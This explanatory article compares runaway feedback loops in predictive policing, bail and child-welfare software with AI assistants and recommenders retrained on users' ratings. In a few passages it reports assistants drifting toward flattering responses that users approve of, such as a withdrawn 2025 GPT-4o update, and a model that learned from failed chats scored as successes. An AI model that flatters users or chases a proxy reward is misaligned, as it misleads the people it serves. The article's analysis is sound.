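# What policing, bail and child-welfare feedback loops teach about AI assistants retrained on user interactions

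## How agencies and AI companies retrain on the results of their own decisions

In a retraining loop, a deployed model's decisions shape the data used to train its next version. Police forces, courts and child-welfare agencies have used prediction software of this kind. It forecasts crime, missed court dates or harm to a child from records partly shaped by the agencies' own earlier decisions. Companies that run AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do something similar when they train new versions on what users typed and how they reacted. Operators of recommenders, the systems that pick the next video or post, do this too. Researchers have worked out in some detail how the institutional loops go wrong. How they go wrong often depends on details, such as who fills in the record and whose outcomes are missing from it, that may or may not apply to a chatbot.

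A model informs a decision, which affects what somebody records afterwards. Developers train a new model on that record and deploy it, and the cycle starts over. The most important entry in the record is the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict, such as an arrest, a missed court date or a thumbs-up. It is usually a proxy label, which stands in for something people care about but can't record directly. For example, agencies use arrests as a proxy for crime, and AI companies use a user's approval as a proxy for benefit to the user.

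*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop in institutions, where a database of past decisions and outcomes is used to train new models, which human officials then consult. Those past decisions already reflect a mix of official policy, priority rules and the discretion of individual staff, so even the first model learns from data shaped by people's choices.

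### Patrols, bail and hotline calls

Predictive policing software typically divides a city into small areas and scores each one by how much crime is predicted there in the coming shift or day. Commanders send extra patrols to the high-scoring areas. Officers record the offences they come across, which are limited to the places they patrol, and residents report others. Both kinds of record can be added to the data used for the next forecast.

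In bail decisions, the model estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial. The judge sees the score and chooses between release, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention. The court finds out whether defendants turn up only if they are released, so a later model has to learn from the people whom judges let out. Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 figure that over 60% of the US population lives in jurisdictions with these risk-scoring tools.

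When someone calls a hotline to report suspected child abuse, a screener at the agency decides whether to send a caseworker. In some places, the screener uses a risk score that software computes from the family's history in public records. After a visit, the family's file may come to include a finding of neglect or the child's removal from home, and these entries can serve as labels for training the next model. The file is much thinner when the screener decides not to send anyone.

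None of these cycles is automatic. Liu and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions lack the data or staff to train a model, so they use a public tool or buy one from a vendor, often one built for a different population. A county that buys a fixed scoring formula and never refits it completes only the first two steps of the loop. The tool may still be bad, but retraining doesn't compound its errors.

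A judge who dislikes the score can also ignore it, whereas an assistant's response usually goes straight to the user, with no official to overrule it. Liu and colleagues leave online platforms outside their framework partly because, in the systems they study, officials use the tool and the people it concerns can only respond, appeal or contest. A chatbot user both uses the tool and is the person it concerns, and often supplies the label too.

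### How users' reactions reach an assistant

To build an assistant, a company first trains a base model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, a stage called pre-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that follows. The company trains the base model on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

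The scores have to come from somewhere, and nobody can read every response that a model writes in training. Developers therefore often train a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict approval. In the usual recipe people compare two responses, A and B, to the same prompt. The reward model assigns each a number, $r_A$ and $r_B$, and training adjusts those numbers until they match the choices people made under the formula

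$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have equal scores, comparisons should split evenly between them. A response that leads by one point should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points about 88%. If users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down instead of comparing responses, the reward model can estimate the chance that a response gets a thumbs-up. Either way, it then scores responses that no user has seen, so a modest number of ratings can influence a lot of training.

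User approval is rarely the only thing that counts. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the response, and agreement with its Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. In the simplest arrangement the total reward is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots$$

and the weights matter as much as the signals. Adding a term for user approval reduces the relative pull of every other term, even if nobody touches the other weights. OpenAI added such a term, built from thumbs data, in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that it withdrew within days.

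Thumbs ratings are the most explicit signal a user can give. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* mentions that the company's models can learn from them in aggregate. Emoji reactions are quicker to give but harder to interpret; Meta has trained on the "Love" reactions that users leave on its assistant's messages. Coding tools can also log whether a programmer accepts, changes or ignores a suggestion. Cursor, an AI code editor, has retrained on such choices every few hours. GitHub, which runs the coding assistant Copilot, may train on accepted and modified outputs, thumbs ratings, the code around the cursor and the way a user navigates between files.

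Follow-up messages contain more information but are harder to interpret. A user who writes "thanks, that worked" has in effect rated the answer, and so has one who asks the same question again in capitals. A developer has to turn that text into a score, probably by using another model.

Return visits are the hardest signal to use because they can't be tied to a particular response. In OpenAI's account, usage patterns come in after training, when the company gives a candidate model to a small share of users and compares it with the current one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. User behaviour can still shape the next model this way. If a company never trained on return visits but always launched the candidate that brought more of them, it would still be selecting for return visits, though in much coarser steps.

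A company can also train on a conversation without using the user's approval. Google has reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and judge whether the responses were low quality, inaccurate or harmful. The reviewers also suggest better responses, which Google uses to improve its models, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The label in this case comes from the reviewer, not the user. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* states that conversations its systems flag for safety review may be used to train models for the team that enforces its usage rules.

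### How a recommender learns from clicks and watch time

A recommender selects from a catalogue where an assistant composes. When someone opens the app, a first stage typically cuts millions of items down to a few hundred. A ranking model then estimates, for each one, how likely this person is to click and how long they would watch. One simple score multiplies the two:

$$s = P(\text{click}) \times E[\text{watch time} \mid \text{click}]$$

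Suppose a short clip has a 30% chance of a click and would hold the viewer for 60 seconds, while a longer video has a 10% chance and would hold them for 300. An operator that ranks by expected watch time puts the video first, because its expected watch time is 30 seconds and the clip's is 18. Ranking by clicks alone would put the clip first for the same viewer, because the operator chose a different label.

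The app logs what it showed and what the person did. An item the person clicked becomes a positive example, an item they scrolled past becomes a negative one, and an item the app never showed yields no example. The next ranking model trains on that log. Because watching counts as a signal, every active user supplies labels without pressing a rating button, and operators can retrain often.

### Which assistants train on conversations by default

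In late 2026, AI companies normally train on conversations from consumer accounts, though users can usually turn this off. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) reports that most major chatbots train on these conversations by default. *Données personnelles* (Begeek, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok among them, and treats Meta separately because its rules vary by country.

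The companies' own policies mostly support this. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says data sharing is "enabled for you by default" on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans. Microsoft trains on conversations with its consumer Copilot unless the user opts out, but it excludes users who are under 18, not signed in, or in any of several countries, including Brazil and South Korea. It also trains on search and news data from Bing and MSN and on people's interactions with ads, so its AI models learn from some of the behaviour that recommender systems also use. GitHub made training on individual Copilot users' data the default on 24 April 2026. Google may train its generative models on chats while a setting called Keep activity is on. In March 2025 Google described the setting, under its earlier name, as on by default for adults.

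Claude is a less clear-cut case. Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users opted in. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) instead required every consumer user to choose whether to allow training, with a deadline of 8 October 2025 for existing accounts. The company keeps the data for five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic presents this as asking permission, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classes it as opt-out because the new terms allow training unless the user disables the setting. Both descriptions are fair, though people who click through the pop-up without reading it will probably experience it as opt-out.

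Meta has offered users the least control over training. Clark (2023), a Meta product director, states in *Privacy Matters*, a post the company amended in November 2025, that Meta uses what people share with its AI features to improve its products and may train on messages shared with those features. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) found no way to opt out of training except in Brazil and Europe, although users could delete their chats. In September 2026, Begeek reported that the rules still differed by country, with a right to object in the EU.

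OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and GitHub leave out business customers by default, so these loops run mainly on data from consumers and individual programmers. But users who have opted out of training can still end up in the data if they give feedback. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if such a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the entire conversation may go into training. Similarly, feedback from a Google user with Keep activity off can bring in the last 24 hours of that person's chats. The data from people who opted out therefore comes from times when they felt strongly enough to rate something.

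Memory and personalisation differ from retraining, in which what some users reward changes the answers all users get. An assistant with memory stores notes about one person and adds them to the text the model processes before answering that person. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same, so the model doesn't change for anyone else. Microsoft lets Copilot users refuse training and keep personalisation, and Google has separate settings for Memory and Keep activity. Since 16 December 2025, Meta (2025) has used people's chats with Meta AI to personalise the content and ads it recommends to them in most regions. This changes each person's feed but not the shared assistant, although the clicks that follow may well train the recommender.

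### Four questions to put to any loop

In policing, the labels come partly from the officers sent out based on the forecast, and in child welfare, from the agency's own caseworkers. For an assistant, they may come from the user, a paid reviewer, or a reward model that imitates one of them. Users of recommender systems produce labels constantly without meaning to.

Only some decisions reveal an outcome. A court can observe whether a defendant returns for trial only if it releases them. Similarly, an AI assistant could have answered a question in many ways, but the user can rate only the response they received.

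A decision can change the outcome that is later used for retraining. A patrol may deter the burglary it was sent to catch. A confident answer may persuade the user that it was a good answer, which makes the training label less reliable if that label is the user's opinion.

GitHub reports that training on data from Microsoft employees brought "meaningful improvements", and its example is a higher acceptance rate for suggestions. But acceptance is also among the signals GitHub collects for training, so the rate is not a measure from outside the loop. A higher rate is good evidence that programmers take more of Copilot's suggestions, but someone would have to count bugs to learn whether the accepted code has fewer of them.

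## How small differences take over, from police patrols to response styles

A retraining loop can run away even with one police officer, two neighbourhoods and nobody acting in bad faith. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* using an urn, a container of coloured balls with which mathematicians study processes whose past results affect later ones. How much of the result applies to a chatbot depends on the details of the model.

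### An urn that decides where the officer goes

The urn holds red balls for area A and black balls for area B, one for each crime on record. Each day has three steps:

1. The department draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the area of that colour and puts the ball back.
2. The officer comes across a crime with probability $\lambda_A$ in area A, or $\lambda_B$ in area B.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds a ball of that area's colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

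The share of red balls is both the model's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. The set-up favors the police, because the officer finds crime at the true rate in both places.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. Each should then get half the patrols, but the urn doesn't tend towards that split. In the long run, A's share settles at a random value drawn from a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the department has a short record and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the outcome is left to luck, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. If the record is longer and the urn starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the final share will almost certainly be within a few points of the initial 62%, so the department's existing imbalance persists.

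Now let the rates differ slightly, with 10% in area A and 11% in area B. If the urn holds $n_A$ and $n_B$ balls, the chance that the next new ball is for B is

$$\frac{n_B \lambda_B}{n_A \lambda_A + n_B \lambda_B}$$

When A and B have equal numbers of balls, B's chance of getting the next one is 52.4%, which is also its true share of crime. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, that chance rises to 54.8%. At every mix, B's share of new balls is larger than its share of the old ones, so its share of the urn tends to keep growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, B ends up with all the patrols.

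The proof concerns the limit, though, and the urn can take a very long time to get there. Starting from 100 recorded crimes in each area, the average drift brings B to about 59% by the time the record holds 10,000 crimes, and to about 69% at a million. At that rate, no precinct will ever reach the limit. Larger differences between areas speed up the drift. Dropping old records does too, because the newer, more lopsided ones then make up more of the data. Ensign and colleagues simulate this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round.

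### The Oakland simulation

The data for those simulations came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which tested the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments. The algorithm assumes that a crime, like an earthquake, raises the chance of another nearby. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes how Lum and Isaac ran it on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, and compared the results with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey. The estimated drug use was spread across the city, while the police records clustered in two mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods. The algorithm followed the records and would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. When Lum and Isaac added a 20% chance that police would discover extra crimes in the targeted places,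 its predictions shifted further towards those places.

Ensign and colleagues took the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents and used their counts, 609 and 379, as the starting numbers of balls in the urn. For the true rates, they used estimated drug-use incidents, 3.69 and 2.82 a day. The first region should therefore get 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share rose to 100%. They got the same result when they paired it with a region that had only seven recorded incidents, where the first region's correct share was 61.0%.

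In 300 simulated runs of a year each, the forecasts from PredPol's actual algorithm varied greatly from one run to the next and didn't converge on the correct shares. The 100% figure comes from the urn model, not PredPol's software.

### What residents' reports change

So far, the only crimes on record are the ones the officer finds. Residents also report crimes, and can do so whether or not a patrol is nearby.

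If the crime rate is 0.1 in area A and 0.3 in area B, and discovered and reported crimes have equal weight, reports add an average of 0.05 balls for A and 0.15 for B each day. The officer's daily visit adds, on average, another 0.05 for A if the officer goes there, or another 0.15 for B if the officer goes there instead.

| Officer visits | Average balls added for A | Average balls added for B |
|---|---|---|
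| Area A | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Area B | 0.05 | 0.30 |

If A receives a share $x$ of the patrols, the urn is in balance when A's share of the new balls is also $x$:

$$x = \frac{0.05 + 0.05x}{0.35 - 0.10x}$$

The solution is $x = 0.177$, so Area A gets 17.7% of the patrols despite having 25% of the crime, whatever the starting data. Including residents' reports prevents the runaway but leaves a stable error, which grows with the weight given to the officer's own discoveries. If discoveries have 90% of the weight, A gets 4.7% of the patrols, and if they have 10%, it gets 24.0%. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate, which is doubtful.

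### Discarding records from places with many patrols

The urn model goes wrong because crimes pile up on record wherever the officer goes most often. Ensign and colleagues correct this by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to patrol frequency. If the officer spends 90% of days in area A and 10% in area B, the department discards 90% of the crimes discovered in A and 10% of those discovered in B. When the crime rates are equal, the two areas then contribute equally to the record, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. Reports from residents need a smaller adjustment, which is to count those from the unpatrolled area at full weight.

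This fix changes only the inputs, so a department could use it with software it bought and can't modify. The simulated PredPol forecasts then fluctuated around the correct shares, although they were still noisy. Giving each record less weight as patrols become more frequent has the same effect without discarding anything, and developers can reweight users' ratings by propensity on the same principle.

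One drawback of the fix is that the department discards 82% of the crimes its officer discovers in the 90/10 example. The fix also depends on chance playing a part in where the officer goes, as it does in the urn model but not in PredPol. Brantingham explains in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* that PredPol picks the sites with the highest estimated risk. The discarding rule would remove every crime discovered at a site patrolled on every shift, and a site that was never patrolled would have no discovered crimes to keep. The department would have to send some patrols to places with low forecasts to find out what happens there. This is called exploration, or sometimes taking an action that looks worse to learn its outcome.

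### PredPol's reply and the Los Angeles trial

Brantingham, who co-founded PredPol, argues that drug crime is unusual because police learn about it mostly through their own work, whereas they learn about most property crime because somebody calls them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) adds that when forecasts use reported crime, any self-reinforcement directs patrols towards places where residents are asking for help.

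Lum answered PredPol's objections in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. The Oakland data were already crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. The loop can also start from unbiased data, because sending police where the algorithm predicts crime and then training on what they find will make even a representative record unrepresentative. Isaac also cites emails in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the software could predict.

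In the worked example, when residents' reports carry 90% of the weight, the patrol share is 24.0% instead of 25%, an error that hardly matters. So Brantingham has a good case on burglary and car theft, provided people report them at similar rates everywhere, but a weak one on any offence that police mostly discover on their own.

The Los Angeles trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, officers received a map of twenty 500-foot-square boxes to patrol when they had time. A random draw decided whether the algorithm or a police analyst chose the boxes, and the officers didn't know which. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analyst's, but the algorithm's boxes also had more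 crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar for both sets of boxes in two divisions. In the third, the rate was lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% in the analyst's.

This is decent evidence that replacing the analyst with the algorithm didn't change whom officers arrested. The developers' involvement calls for some caution; R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* notes that a favourable 2015 study of PredPol's field trials had several authors with a financial stake in the company. A bigger limitation is that the arrest analysis doesn't test for a runaway loop. It didn't measure whether patrols narrowed to fewer places over time, and an analyst who works from past crime records may create a loop too. Algorithm days and analyst days were also mixed within the same divisions, so each method presumably used records that the other had helped to create.

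The Markup (2021) later analysed 5.9 million real PredPol forecasts for 38 US police agencies. The software targeted the neighbourhoods with the most Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 departments that released arrest data, arrest rates in the forecast areas were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime there that day. In those places, forecasts therefore seem to have done little to add police records, which is a necessary step in the feedback loop. Perhaps officers ignored the forecasts, but almost no department would release data on that.

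*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found in a simulation that patrols in Baltimore would be less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day. The evidence for this runaway effect comes from mathematics and simulated cities, and the field data so far neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### Recommenders that change what people like

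The urn model counts crimes without dividing by patrols, so an area that gets nine times as many visits looks nine times as dangerous. Recommenders mostly avoid this mistake because their logs include the items people scrolled past. An item with 110 clicks from 1,000 showings has a click rate of 11%, and one with 10 clicks from 100 showings has a rate of 10%, so the first item gains no advantage from being shown more.

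A recommender can still turn a small difference into a large one by ranking. If an app always shows whichever item has the higher estimated click rate, the 11% item gets every showing and the 10% item gets none. The app can also pick the worse item. If it tries each item 20 times before choosing, the better one has about a 10% chance of getting no clicks. If the other gets even one click, an app that never explores will not show the better item again.

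*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies a different loop, in which people's interests change with what they see. In its simulation, the app shows one user five items at a time, and each click or non-click slightly shifts the user's interest in that item. Of the five recommenders compared, one chose at random and the other four quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure.

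A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests narrowed them faster than two that had to learn from clicks. In policing, better estimates of the crime rates would fix the problem, but this recommender's estimates are already right, and the user's interests still narrow. Exploration usually slows the narrowing, but it can also help the system discover the items that reinforce themselves most strongly. Jiang and colleagues' more reliable remedy is to keep adding new items and limit how often the app shows each one.

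They assume that exposure strengthens interest, but the field evidence they cite is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues (2014) found that users of the film site MovieLens received and chose a narrower range of films over time. Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) found that on Facebook, people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did.

In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) model several competing platforms that each learn only from the users who choose them. They find cases where the platforms almost surely end up with models that are arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, even though there is a model that would serve everyone well. This could happen to AI assistants too. An assistant that starts out slightly better at code will attract programmers and learn mainly from them, so its training data may never show how badly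 it serves everyone else.

### Response styles with a fixed or moving reference

The scores from an assistant's reward model are closer to click rates than to counts of crimes. Giving a type of response more often doesn't by itself raise its score. In the usual form of reinforcement learning from feedback, developers also penalise the assistant for moving away from a reference model, typically the version that it was at the start of this stage of training. Training then looks for the response probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

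$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \beta \, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the reference model's. The solution is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the reference model uses two styles equally often, one chatty and one brisk. Chatty responses get a reward of 0.11, brisk ones get 0.10, and the penalty has a strength of 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of a chatty response by $e^{0.01/0.1}$, or about 1.105, so chatty responses go from 50% to 52.5%. If the company trains each new version against the same reference, and the rewards don't change, chatty responses stay at 52.5% no matter how many versions it trains.

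If the company instead resets the reference to its latest model each round, the odds of a chatty response grow by a factor of 1.105 every round. The share of chatty responses reaches 73% after 10 rounds, 88% after 20 and about 95% after 30. Unlike the urn, this process doesn't slow down as the record gets longer.

Thirty rounds with the reference reset each time have the same result as one round with a penalty one-thirtieth as strong. A fixed reference therefore only helps if the penalty is strong enough, and resetting it effectively weakens the penalty a little every round, perhaps without anyone deciding to. A company that builds each major version from a fresh base model may reset rarely. If a company updates its deployed model every few hours, as Cursor has done, and measures the penalty from the previous update, it could complete thirty rounds in about a week.

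Assistants' responses can also become less varied without any ratings. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models people with different needs who work with an AI that later trains on the results. People with typical needs accept the default output because explaining what they want isn't worth the effort. People with less typical needs do explain, but their results still end up closer to the default than they wanted. The next model learns from both groups, and in simulations its outputs become less varied over time, though the people who explain their needs slow this down.

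When there is little data, a few early mistakes can decide the outcome. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that helped simulated shoppers and was retrained every night on their reactions. A separate component judged from the shopper's words whether the model had succeeded. In one experiment, two of the five runs scored 55 and 57 on a daily exam by day 14, close to the 62 scored by runs that used the true outcomes. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. On the first night, each of these three had trained on one to three polite goodbyes that the component had mistaken for success. In one such goodbye, a shopper thanked the model warmly and left without the loafers they had asked for. Failed attempts made up 96–100% of all the training data in those three runs.

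This resembles an urn that starts with one ball of each colour. Three misread goodbyes would make no difference to a company that trains on millions of conversations, but they could matter a lot to one that trains a separate model for each business customer or retrains soon after launching a new product.

### When concentration is a mistake

Ensign and colleagues judge the urn by whether an area with 25% of the crime gets 25% of the patrols. By that standard, sending every patrol to one area is an error. Nobody has a similar goal for response styles. If chatty responses are slightly better for everyone, the ideal share is 100%, and an assistant that stops at 52.5% gives almost half its users the worse style. So one style taking over is not in itself evidence that anything went wrong.

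Concentration on one response style can become a problem when users need different things. Suppose 60% of users want short answers, 40% want long ones, and each is satisfied only by the kind they want. An assistant that always gives short answers satisfies 60% of them. One that copies the policing goal of a proportional mix, and picks short answers at random 60% of the time, satisfies only 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The best assistant works out from the conversation what each user wants and satisfies nearly everyone. An assistant that concentrates on one style may lose this ability to tell users apart, and aiming for a proportional mix does nothing to protect it.

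Concentration is also harmful when the reward is wrong. Suppose users approve of chatty responses slightly more, but those responses score 0.02 lower on a better measure of users' interests. Compared with an even split, training against a fixed reference lowers the average response's score on that measure by 0.0005, and resetting the reference thirty times lowers it by 0.009, about 18 times as much. Resetting magnifies the gap between the styles whether or not the reward ranks them correctly.

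If the error were only random noise, more data would fix it. If the reward is the share of users who press thumbs-up, telling 11% from 10% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 15,000 ratings of each style, which a popular assistant can collect. But if users systematically approve of something that is bad for them, more ratings will only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

### Failures when users and the AI want the same thing

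Even an assistant that shares its users' aims can go wrong through retraining. *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, by Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, proves this for a simplified model in which users adapt to the AI and their prompts only partly reveal what they want. The AI retrains greedily, meaning each version does whatever looks best on the data so far, without exploring.

In the first failure, the system never explores enough to find the best available outcome, so it settles on a worse one. Suppose an assistant is bad at spreadsheet formulas and users learn not to ask for them. The next round of data then contains few such requests, so the new version is hardly any better at formulas, and users are right to keep avoiding them. Banihashem and colleagues show that this kind of failure has a positive probability in every version of the problem they study. That probability could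 be small, so a company can't use the result to predict how often the failure will happen.

In the second failure, retraining makes the system strictly worse than it was at the start. This happens only in some versions of the problem, but it doesn't depend on one exact combination of numbers. It seems more worrying than the first failure, because it means a company can't assume greedy retraining will at least do no harm.

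Assistants explore somewhat by default, because they choose among possible responses partly at random. In the example with two styles, an assistant with a fixed reference still gives brisk responses 47.5% of the time, so users keep rating them and the company can notice if the reward was wrong. After thirty resets the share is about 5%, and after a hundred it is one response in 22,000, so as the resets magnify a mistake, the company also loses the ratings that would reveal it.

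A company can prevent this by reserving a small share of responses for the less popular style. If it gives brisk responses 1% of the time and they really do score 0.01 lower, the average score falls by 0.0001. At a million responses a day, users still get 10,000 brisk responses to rate.

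## Outcomes seen only for some decisions, from bail to delivered responses

A court never learns how the people it detained would have behaved if released, and it can't release a few dangerous-looking defendants just to find out. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone observes its outcome. An AI company, by contrast, can get more ratings for an unpopular response style by sending that style more often.

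De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the problem as a gap between two probabilities. Let $X$ stand for everything in a defendant's file, such as age, charge and past convictions, and let $Y = 1$ if the defendant would fail after release, by missing court or committing a new crime. The court wants to know

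$$P(Y = 1 \mid X)$$

but its records only reveal

$$P(Y = 1 \mid X, \text{released})$$

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. The judge notices something worrying in the courtroom about 200 of them and detains them. Half of those 200 would have failed if released, compared with 10% of the other 800. The true failure rate for people with this file is therefore 18%, but the rate among the 800 who were released is 10%. A model trained on the 800 will predict 10% for everyone, and a court that relied on it to release all 1,000 would get nearly twice the failures it expected. Collecting more records of released defendants would make the 10% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 18%.

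The gap exists because judges act on more than the file. They may notice that a defendant is drunk, or that a sister has come to court to offer a place to stay. If such details also predict failure, released and detained people with the same file differ in risk, and the model can't use the file to correct for the difference. The model can also overestimate risk, because a judge who mistakes nervousness for guilt may detain people who are safer than average. The records of released defendants could look the same in both cases.

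Some cases have no outcomes at all. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that in New Hampshire, people arrested for murder or for an alleged violation of a domestic-violence protective order may be ineligible for release. A model will still produce a risk score for them, but only from data on people who faced other charges.

Unknown outcomes are usually left blank in bail data, but medical data sometimes contain assumed values for them, which can be worse. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study records that count untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease, so a model trained on such records may recommend testing women less often than men. The next set of records would then contain even fewer diagnoses of women.

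### Comparing strict judges with lenient ones

Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. A defendant whom a strict judge detained might have gone home under a lenient one. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, use these differences in a method called contraction, which compares a model with human judges using only outcomes that somebody observed. With invented numbers, it works like this:

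1. The most lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 of them failed.
2. The model ranks those 900 by predicted risk and "detains" the riskiest 100. Suppose 45 of these had in fact failed. That leaves 800 released defendants and 90 failures.
3. A stricter judge released 800 of another 1,000 defendants, and 100 of them failed.

At the same release rate, the lenient judge and the model together have 90 failures, and the stricter judge has 100. The comparison is fair because cases were assigned at random, so both judges saw the same mix of people.

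Contraction can remove people from the most lenient judge's released group but can't add anyone that judge detained, so it never tests whether a model could safely release more people than that judge did. It also tests the model in combination with a human, because the judge had already used courtroom impressions to pick the first 100 people to detain. A model working alone would not have had that help. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

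*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied similar comparisons to about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released almost half of the defendants the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%. In a simulation where the algorithm chose whom to release, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no increase in the jailed population, or the jailed population fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means missed court dates, because New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court.

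Those two percentages are uncertain because Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. They based the estimates on released defendants with similar files, assuming that the two groups would behave alike, which selective labels make doubtful. The comparisons between lenient and strict judges don't need this assumption and also favoured the algorithm, so the direction of the result is more secure than its size. Rambachan later reached a compatible conclusion by a different method, estimating that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports.

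### Why judge assignment usually gives only a range

Economists call the random assignment of judges an instrumental variable because it affects whether a defendant goes free but is otherwise unrelated to the defendant's risk. In *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, Chen, Li and Mao (2025) work out what a court can and can't learn from this random assignment.

The records of the two invented judges give a range for the share of defendants who would fail if the court released everyone. Under the lenient judge, 13.5% of all defendants were released and failed. Another 10% stayed in jail, any number of whom might have failed if released, so the true rate is between 13.5% and 23.5%. The strict judge's record gives a range of 10% to 30%. Because both judges saw the same mix of people, the true rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 13.5% to 23.5%. Chen and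 colleagues prove that nobody can narrow such a range without further assumptions. The range is never wider than the most lenient judge's detention rate.

A formula for a single number also exists. It divides the difference in failures between the judges by the difference in releases:

$$\frac{13.5\% - 10\%}{90\% - 80\%} = 35\%$$

But 35% can't be the average risk, because it is well above the top of the range. It is closer to the risk of the defendants whom the lenient judge released and the strict judge would have held, who are riskier than most. The ratio equals the average only under the additional condition that, among defendants with the same file, a person's risk is unrelated to how much their release depends on which judge they get. Chen and colleagues consider this condition often implausible, and it is plainly false in the example.

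Even reading 35% as the risk of the "extra" defendants assumes that a strict judge is stricter with every defendant. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* shows how this assumption can fail, using three invented judges who decide whether people were negligent. The judge who finds the most people liable (59%) does so for only 5% of those who had been careful, while the judge who finds the fewest liable (51%) does so for 45% of the careful ones. These judges differ in accuracy as well as severity. A bail judge who releases more people overall may likewise jail some whom a stricter colleague would free. The range from 13.5% to 23.5% still holds, because it doesn't depend on any assumption about how the judges' decisions relate to each other.

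Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known repayment histories, after hiding some of the outcomes based on the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. A classifier trained to do well in the worst case within the range beat one trained with the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held. They suspect this is because the ratio is hard to estimate from limited data. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with a more rigorous replacement for the heuristics that evaluators currently use.

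### Hotline calls that nobody investigates

The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, receives more than 15,000 calls a year. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed all 83,311 referrals from 2010 to 2014, which concerned 47,305 children. Each referral had over 800 variables, but only those that hotline workers screened in for investigation had a label showing whether the county placed the child outside the home within 730 days.

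Researchers trained one model to predict the child-welfare worker's decision and another to predict placement. Every call ends in a decision, so the first model has no missing labels, but the second can learn only from calls that were investigated. If the second model gives high scores to calls that workers would almost certainly screen out, either the workers or the model must be wrong about those families.

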